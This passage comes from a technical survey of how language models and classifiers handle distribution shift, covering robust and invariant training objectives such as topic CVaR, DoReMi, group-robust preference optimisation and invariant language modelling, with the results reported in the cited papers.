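### Where the link breaks

Miller and colleagues found some of the exceptions in their experiments. On tumour images from a new hospital, models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50% to 95%. On CIFAR-10 images with random noise added to each pixel, the line explained only 44% of the variation. When the noise had the same statistical structure as the images, it explained 93%, in agreement with their theory.

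Pretraining can also move a model above the line relating in-distribution to out-of-distribution accuracy. On CIFAR-10.2, pretrained models that were fine-tuned stayed on the same line as models trained from scratch, but those used without fine-tuning lost less accuracy under the shift. Prompted language models in the BOSS experiment had a similar advantage, though Miller and colleagues' evidence comes entirely from images.

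Accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on shifted data can even be negatively correlated. Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where the best accuracy on shifted data required giving up some accuracy on familiar data. In such cases, researchers who choose models by accuracy on familiar data would miss the ones that do best on shifted data, and could wrongly conclude that no trade-off exists. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, together with many features irrelevant to the task, can be enough to make the correlation negative. This is probably because a model can fit wrong labels only by using irrelevant features, which may change under the shift.

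Yuan and colleagues found several patterns when they compared models on BOSS. As in-distribution scores improved, shifted scores in question answering rose slowly at first and faster after a turning point. In NLI, shifted scores fell and then rose, forming a V. The researchers suggest that mid-sized models get better at an easier task, such as detecting word overlap, while more capable ones learn to ignore that shortcut. The OPT results on HANS fit the rising half of the V, where a larger model reduces the need for special training against the shortcut. On PAWS, a different test, even 30 billion parameters may not be enough.

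The clearest negative relationship was in toxicity detection, where models that did better on CivilComments did worse on AdvCivil. Yuan and colleagues attribute this to shortcuts that the adversarial changes removed, but the mix of labels may also contribute. T0-3B, prompted without examples, scored 10.6% on CivilComments and 80.9% on AdvCivil, while LLaMA-7B, prompted with examples, scored 89.7% and 20.2%. These scores would make sense if T0 called almost every comment toxic, LLaMA called almost none toxic, and about a tenth of CivilComments and four fifths of AdvCivil were toxic. A model that learned from CivilComments to label few comments toxic would then lose accuracy on AdvCivil even if it did not rely on any particular word.

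### Experiments from 2026

Two experiments from 2026 used models that generate text, and both found that standard fine-tuning leaves a performance gap under distribution shift. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) split user prompts from real conversations with OpenAI's models by date, type of user and location. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen2.5-14B and Llama3-8B on one part and tested them on another, in 192 combinations. As a reference, they trained a second copy of each model on data from the new source. GPT-4o then judged which of the two gave the better answer.

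The model without data from the new source lost 73% of these comparisons on average, and 88% when the shift was between types of user. Two equally good models would each lose at most half. The loss rates don't measure how much worse the answers were, and a small but consistent difference in style could produce a high rate if the judge noticed it.

*Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares ordinary fine-tuning with fine-tuning on deliberately altered data. It measures relative degradation, the share of its performance that a model loses on altered test inputs. Average degradation was 78.2% before fine-tuning, 12.8% after ordinary fine-tuning and 8.2% after fine-tuning on altered data. Ordinary fine-tuning therefore reduced degradation by 65.4 percentage points, compared with 70.0 for fine-tuning on altered data.

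The remaining 4.6 points came with a trade-off. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, the models trained on altered data did best on the altered problems, but the models with ordinary fine-tuning did best on the original ones.

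## Robust and invariant objectives for models that generate text

Developers train a text-generating model to predict each next word, with the same logarithmic loss as a classifier. The model has no fixed list of labels, so groups such as "contradiction, no negation word" no longer exist, and anyone applying group DRO or IRM first has to decide what counts as a group or an environment. Researchers have used topics, data sources, countries and types of reasoning error. They usually measure such models by perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per word. A model with a perplexity of 32 is as uncertain, on average, as if it were guessing among 32 equally likely words.

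### Worst-case loss over topics

*Distributionally Robust Language Modeling* (Oren, Sagawa and colleagues, 2019) showed that adding training text can make a language model worse. A model trained only on Yelp reviews had a perplexity of 32 on new reviews, while one trained on 10% reviews and 90% news had a perplexity of 43. Standard training minimises the average loss, so the second model mostly learnt to predict news.

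The most direct remedy is to minimise the average loss over the fraction $\alpha$ of sentences with the highest loss. This is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the group-free form of DRO that Liu and colleagues later tried on MultiNLI with little success. CVaR failed badly for language modelling, with perplexity above 80 for every mixture of reviews and news at $\alpha = 0.2$.

Oren and colleagues explain the failure of CVaR with a toy language of six sentences, one of which is ungrammatical and almost never occurs. That sentence has the highest loss because a good model should give it a very low probability. If $\alpha$ is small enough, a model trained with CVaR gives all six sentences the same probability. In a real corpus, the fifth of sentences with the highest loss can likewise consist of garbled text that would never make up a whole test set.

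They therefore allowed only the proportions of topics to change. A clustering algorithm sorted the training sentences into ten topics by their vocabulary. If $p_{\text{train}}(z)$ is the share of topic $z$ in the training data and $L_z$ the average loss on it, the objective is

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{p} \; \sum_z p(z)\, L_z(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad p(z) \le \frac{p_{\text{train}}(z)}{\alpha} \;\text{ for every } z$$

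With $\alpha = 0.2$, a topic that makes up 10% of the training data can make up at most 50% of the worst-case distribution. Group DRO has no such cap, so its worst case is always a single group.

This still leaves a problem with the loss, because some topics are harder to predict than others. Suppose the best possible model would have a loss of 4.5 per word on news and 3.5 on reviews, and the current model has 4.6 and 4.0. News has the higher loss, so a worst-case objective concentrates on it, although the model can improve there by only 0.1. On reviews it could improve by 0.5. Oren and colleagues correct for this by subtracting a baseline from each topic's loss:

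$$L_z(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim z}\big[-\log p_\theta(x)\big] - H_z$$

Here $H_z$ is the entropy of the topic, the lowest average loss that any model could reach on it. Its value for real text is unknown, so they estimated it by training a bigram model, which predicts each word from the previous one alone, for every topic. A bigram model's loss is far above the true entropy, but this does not matter if the excess is about the same for every topic, because shifting every estimate by the same amount does not change which topic is worst.

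The algorithm keeps a running average of each topic's loss, sorts the topics by that average, and gives those with the highest averages as much weight as the cap allows. Take three topics with training shares of 10%, 80% and 10% and baselined losses of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.7. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the third topic gets a share of 50%, the first gets the remaining 50% and the second gets nothing. The algorithm multiplies each gradient step by the ratio of the topic's new share to its training share, which is 5 for the two small topics and 0 for the large one. Oren and colleagues never let the ratio fall below 0.1, one of three changes they made to keep training stable.

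On the mixture with 10% reviews, topic CVaR lowered perplexity on reviews by 5.5 points, half of the 11-point increase caused by the added news. It also lowered perplexity by 4 points on TripAdvisor hotel reviews, which resemble restaurant reviews but did not appear in training. Stopping standard training early, when the model did best on reviews, gave little improvement. Without the baseline, training concentrated almost entirely on news, and the model did worse on reviews as the share of news grew.

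The gains depend on a large mismatch between training and test data. When reviews made up 70% of the training data, the added news slightly helped the standard model. On a training set of reviews alone, setting $\alpha$ to 0.2 raised perplexity by about two points compared with standard training. Topic CVaR was also worse at predicting common news sentences, as expected from an objective that reduces the weight on the majority topic.

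### Choosing the pretraining mixture

Xie, Pham and colleagues (2023), in *DoReMi*, use group DRO to choose training data and then discard the model that it trained. Their groups are the sources of a pretraining dataset, such as Wikipedia, GitHub and web pages. The method has three steps:

1. Train a small reference model in the standard way on some initial mixture.
2. Train a second small model, the proxy, with group DRO on the excess loss, which is the proxy's loss minus the reference model's loss on the same text.
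3. Average the group weights over the second run, draw a new dataset in those proportions, and train a large model on it in the standard way.

The reference model has the same role as the bigram baseline of Oren and colleagues. Inherently unpredictable text has a high loss under both models, so its excess loss is small, as it is for text that both models predict well. Xie and colleagues got a less useful mixture when they used only the proxy's loss or only the reference model's.

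Xie and colleagues tested the method on the Pile, an 800-gigabyte dataset with 22 domains. They used two models with 280 million parameters each to choose the training mixture for a model with 8 billion. The share of general web text rose from 11.2% to 60.6%, while scientific papers from arXiv fell from 10.5% to 0.4%. The large model still had lower perplexity than the baseline in all 22 domains, including arXiv. Xie and colleagues suggest that very predictable and very unpredictable domains need fewer examples, and that more text of medium difficulty helps in every domain.

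Average accuracy on five tasks, with one worked example in the prompt, rose by 6.5 points. The model reached the baseline's final accuracy after 75,000 training steps instead of 200,000. Together, the two small models used 8% as much compute as the large one, so the total compute needed to match the baseline fell by a little over half.

In the table, the average loss per token on the Pile weights each domain equally. The last row shows a model of the same size as the proxy, trained in the standard way on the mixture that group DRO produced.

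| Training | 280 million parameters: average loss | Domains better than baseline | 1 billion parameters: average loss | Domains better than baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, default mixture | 2.32 | – | 1.87 | – |
| Group DRO (the proxy) | 2.27 | 19 of 22 | 2.02 | 0 of 22 |
| Standard, mixture from group DRO | 2.13 | 22 of 22 | 1.83 | 19 of 22 |

At one billion parameters, training with group DRO produced a worse model than standard training in every domain, but standard training on the data mixture that group DRO found did better than the baseline in 19 domains. Xie and colleagues suspect that multiplying the loss by weights that change during training works less well at larger sizes than sampling examples in the right proportions. This is evidence against using group DRO directly to pretrain larger models, although it comes from one dataset and from models that are small by current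 standards. The weights also varied with the proxy's size. The larger proxy gave more weight to a different web dataset, and its mixture helped the 8-billion-parameter model less.

The benefit was smaller on the GLaM dataset, which has only eight domains. One round of the method gave about the same accuracy as mixing the domains in equal proportions. A second round, starting from the mixture found in the first, matched a mixture that earlier researchers had tuned on the test tasks.

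### Preference tuning

After pretraining, developers usually tune a model on human preferences. An annotator sees two answers to a prompt and picks the better one. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on these pairs without first building a separate model of what people like. For a prompt $x$ with preferred answer $y_w$ and rejected answer $y_l$, its loss is

$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\!\left( \beta \left[ \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)} \right] \right)$$

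where $\pi$ is the model in training, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the model before preference tuning, $\sigma$ is the logistic function, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the differences count. The loss falls as the model makes the preferred answer relatively more likely. Averaged over all pairs, it favours the preferences of whichever group supplied most of the data.

*Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF* (Ramesh, Hu and colleagues, 2024) replaces the average loss with the loss of the worst group of annotators. It also adds the group's name to the prompt, so the model can learn that different groups prefer different answers. The method therefore needs the group at test time as well as in training, whereas group DRO for classifiers needs it only in training.

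The algorithm adjusts the group weights much as group DRO does, but it samples groups in proportion to their size and multiplies each loss by the total number of examples divided by the number in that group. In the main experiment, this factor was about 8.2 for the smallest group and 3.6 for the largest. As with group DRO, the convergence proof holds only for convex losses, which is the case when only the final layer is tuned.

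The main experiment used Gemma-2B, a publicly available language model, and survey questions answered by people in Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan. For each country, the most popular answer was treated as preferred and a random other answer as rejected. The model was trained with IPO, a variant of DPO that replaces the logarithmic loss with a squared one to keep the model from becoming overconfident. Over five seeds, the robust version of IPO had a lower loss and a higher accuracy on the worst group than ordinary IPO, and the losses of the five groups were closer together.

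The two groups that gained weight during training were already the hardest for the model before preference tuning. If the groups follow the order in which the paper lists the countries, these are Egypt and Japan. Japan has the most data, so weighting small groups more heavily would not have helped it. Synthetic experiments with 300 preference pairs support this, since weighting by group size did almost as well as the robust method when the groups differed only in size, but had no effect when they differed only in difficulty.

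Ramesh and colleagues acknowledge that their method offers no significant advantage when groups are balanced and equally difficult, and that it may lower average performance. They propose a setting that trades worst-group performance against the average, but leave open how to choose it. Their objective also lacks the per-topic baseline that Oren and colleagues found necessary. If members of a group disagree so much that their preferences look random, no model can bring that group's DPO loss below 0.69, so the group can keep a high weight even when there is little left to learn from it.

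Another 2024 method, MaxMin-RLHF by Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues, learns a separate reward model for each subpopulation and then tunes the language model against all of them. Ramesh and colleagues' method doesn't need separate reward models, but they compared it only with ordinary preference tuning and weighting by group size.

### Variables that the model does not observe

Topics, data sources and countries are groups that someone can name, but Lin, Morency and Ben-Michael (2026), in *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift*, study changes in variables that a model has no access to. These variables may be outside the text, such as who wrote or labelled it, or in the text but lost when the model turns the words into numbers.

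They consider a developer who has labelled examples from a source distribution $P$ and only unlabelled texts from a target distribution $Q$. The developer wants to know the model's average loss on $Q$. Let $h$ be the numerical representation of a text, $r(h)$ the ratio of its probability under $Q$ to its probability under $P$, and $g(h)$ a second model's prediction of the loss $\ell$. A standard estimate of the loss on $Q$ is

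$$\hat{L} = \mathbb{E}_P\big[r(h)\,(\ell - g(h))\big] + \mathbb{E}_Q\big[g(h)\big]$$

The second term is the predicted loss on the target texts, and the first corrects it for errors in $g$ on the source texts. The estimate is doubly robust, meaning that it is correct if either $r$ or $g$ is correct.

Now let $r^*$ and $g^*$ be the versions that someone with all the relevant variables would use. The true loss on $Q$ then differs from the estimate by

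$$L - \hat{L} = \mathbb{E}_P\big[(r^* - r)(g^* - g)\big]$$

An omitted variable does damage only if it both differs between source and target and affects the loss. Lin and colleagues turn this into an upper limit on the true loss:

$$L \le \hat{L} + \rho\, C_Y\, C_D\, \sigma\, \nu$$

A developer can measure $\sigma$, the typical error of $g$, and $\nu$, the root mean square of the ratios $r(h)$. The value of $\nu$ is 1 when source and target look identical and grows as they diverge. The other quantities describe the omitted variables. $C_Y^2$ is the share of the squared error of $g$ that they would explain, $C_D^2$ is the proportion by which they would increase $\nu^2$, and $\rho$ is the correlation between the two effects. Suppose the estimated loss is 0.50, $\sigma$ is 0.40, $\nu$ is 1.25 and the developer assumes that $\rho C_Y C_D$ is 0.2. The worst-case loss is then 0.50 + 0.2 × 0.40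 × 1.25 = 0.60.

Lin and colleagues tested the estimate on GPT-4.1, using competition problems from MATH as the source and altered versions of the same problems from MATH-Perturb as the target. The "simple" alterations change details such as the numbers, and the "hard" ones change the reasoning needed. The standard estimate was too optimistic for both, and more so for the hard problems.

They then raised the assumed strength of the omitted variables until the worst-case loss matched the true one. The strength required measures how much the estimate missed, and it was much greater for the hard problems than for the simple ones. The match is not evidence that the limit predicts performance, because an adjustable term can always make up the difference. On the hard set, the estimate missed least when it used GPT-4.1's own representation of the problems. Most of the other models they tried had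 $\nu^2$ close to 1, which means that their representations showed almost no difference between the original problems and the hard ones.

A developer can also train a model to minimise the worst-case loss. On Amazon reviews with artificial labels, where Lin and colleagues could remove known variables, its advantage over the standard correction grew with the strength of the omitted variables. On two real datasets, performance first improved and then declined as they assumed stronger omitted variables:

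| Dataset | Source | Target | Best value of $\rho C_Y C_D$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| EmoBank (how positive a sentence is) | Sentences meant to be positive | Sentences meant to be negative | About 0.8 |
| Hate speech | Comments on Reddit | Comments on Gab | About 0.06 |

The best values for the strength differ by a factor of about 13, and a developer without target labels would have to guess them. Lin and colleagues suggest estimating the strength by comparing the model's features with a richer feature set. Their training experiments mainly used linear models on word-category features, so the results don't show that the objective would help a large language model. The formulas cover text generation, but Lin and colleagues didn't use them to train a text-generating model.

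### Invariant language modelling

Peyrard, Ghotra and colleagues (2021), in *Invariant Language Modeling*, adapted IRM to language models through the game described in *Invariant Risk Minimization Games*. Each environment gets its own final layer, called a head, on top of one shared network $\phi$. The model always predicts with the average of the heads' scores:

$$\hat{y} = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left( \frac{1}{n} \sum_{e=1}^{n} w_e\big(\phi(x)\big) \right)$$

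The algorithm cycles through the environments. At each step, it draws a batch from one environment, computes the loss of the averaged prediction, and updates only the shared network and that environment's head.

The game relates to the IRM constraint because any one head can move the average to any value. If no environment can lower its loss by changing its own head, the average must already be optimal for all of them. On the coloured digits, a model that uses only colour needs a score of 1.39 in the environment where colour is right 80% of the time and 2.20 where it is right 90%. Because colour is not a stable feature, the first head would keep pulling the average down and the second would keep pulling it up, so the game has no stable point.

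The argument describes the end point of the game, and training for a limited number of steps may not reach it. *What Is Missing in IRM Training and Evaluation?* (2023) also gives a reason to doubt that the game learns an invariant predictor, because IRM requires one head that suits all the environments, while the game trains a separate head for each. The paper adds a constraint that makes the heads agree.

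Peyrard and colleagues continued the training of distilBERT and RoBERTa, which fill in hidden words and don't write text from left to right, so their evidence bears only indirectly on text generators. They used three controlled settings:

- For noise, one environment contained clean Wikipedia articles and the other contained articles as raw web code. They tested the models on clean articles.
- For gender bias, one environment contained ordinary text and the other contained text in which they had swapped gendered words such as "he" and "she".
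- For new domains, the environments were 11 domains of the Pile, and the test used nine others.

The table gives distilBERT's perplexity (lower is better) in the noise and new-domain experiments, and its average score on GLUE, a collection of language tasks.

| Training | Clean Wikipedia | Familiar Pile domains | New Pile domains | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model, no further training | 14.43 | – | – | – |
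| Standard | 4.71 | 26.02 | 31.52 | 72.12 |
| Separate head per environment | 4.65 | 22.73 | 31.16 | 72.22 |
| Averaged heads, all updated on every batch | 4.66 | 22.31 | 32.80 | 72.34 |
| Invariant language modelling | 4.43 | 20.25 | 30.32 | 72.45 |

The invariant method did best in every column, but its gains over standard training were small on the data that matter most for generalisation. In the noise experiment, standard training on the same data achieved 97% of the invariant method's improvement over the pretrained model. In the Pile experiment, the invariant method lowered perplexity by 5.8 points on familiar domains and by 1.2 on new ones, which widened the gap between them. This is unexpected, because a method that discards unstable features should, if anything, lose accuracy on familiar data.

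Peyrard and colleagues compared the four ways of training across all their experiments with matched settings. The estimated probability of beating standard training was 0.74 for the invariant method and 0.72 for the version with averaged heads but no turn-taking. Most of the advantage therefore seems to come from averaging the heads, although the invariant method beat this version with a probability of 0.63 in a direct comparison.

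The gender experiment gave the most useful result. Peyrard and colleagues scored bias by hiding a gendered word and comparing the probabilities the model gave to the male and female versions. The score is 0 when the two are equally likely and 1 when the model is certain of either. The pretrained distilBERT scored 0.39, equivalent to a split of about 85 to 15. Standard training removed most of the bias only when there was about as much gender-swapped text as original text. The invariant method did as well with a tenth as much swapped text, and its overall perplexity was no worse.

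Part of that gain may come from sampling. The method alternates between the two environments, so half of the batches come from the swapped text even when it is only a tenth the size of the original. Standard training samples the swapped text in proportion to its size. On CivilComments, balanced sampling explained nearly all of IRM's gain. Training a standard model on equal numbers of batches from the two environments would have shown whether the same is true here.

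### Wrong answers as environments

Researchers also use IRM to interpret results obtained without it. In *Learning from Mistakes*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models with 3 to 32 billion parameters on written-out solutions from a stronger model, Qwen3-8B. Developers usually keep only solutions with correct final answers, but Tian and colleagues also trained on solutions with wrong answers and found that models trained on these generalised better to other kinds of task.

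The table shows average scores on three general reasoning benchmarks after training on mathematics solutions. The last column adds GLOW, the paper's own method of weighting the examples.

| Model | Correct solutions only | Wrong solutions only | Both | Both, with GLOW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.5 | 52.4 | 51.7 | 52.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 51.4 | 66.2 | 65.6 | 67.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 65.9 | 75.8 | 76.7 | 77.6 |
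| Qwen2.5-32B | 71.3 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
| Llama3.1-8B | 36.7 | 51.1 | 51.5 | 53.4 |

Models trained with wrong solutions scored an average of 12 points higher on these benchmarks than models trained with correct ones, but the two scored about the same on new mathematics problems. When models were instead trained on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on many subjects, and tested on mathematics, wrong solutions led by only 2 points, and the two largest models did slightly better with correct ones.

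Tian and colleagues explain the gain by treating each type of error as an environment in the sense of IRM. They argue that a model that sees many kinds of mistake has to learn the features of reasoning that all of them share. But they trained with the ordinary loss, without an IRM penalty or environment labels, so the result is evidence about training data and does not test IRM.

The paper's own counts of error types also fit the explanation poorly. Of the 3,660 wrong mathematics solutions, 71% fall into a single category called "evaluation system", compared with 47% in the largest category for MMLU. The mathematics solutions were less varied by this measure, yet they produced a much larger gain. A direct test would compare models trained on equal amounts of wrong solutions, one set with few error types and the other with many.

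GLOW gives more weight to examples whose loss fell little since the previous epoch. If $\Delta_i$ is the fall in the loss on example $i$, the example's weight is $a\,(1 - \sigma(b\,\Delta_i))$, where $a$ and $b$ are constants. Adding the wrong solutions to the correct ones raised the score by an average of 11.9 points across the five models in the table, and GLOW added another 1.1. The extra data produced most of the improvement, as in the experiment with behavioural test cases. After the same reinforcement learning on school mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.5% on MMLU if it had first been trained with GLOW and 72.8% if it had first been trained with standard fine-tuning.

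GLOW and Fish rest on nearly opposite reasoning. Fish favours updates on which the environments' gradients agree, whereas GLOW gives more weight to the examples whose gradients agree least with the rest, because the loss on those examples falls least. Tian and colleagues did not compare the two, and none of the other experiments on language modelling or preference tuning described here tested Fish.

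None of them tested LP-FT either. LP-FT is less useful for a text-generating model because the model keeps its pretrained word-prediction layer. Preference tuning with a separate reward model could be an exception if developers add a new final layer to produce the reward.
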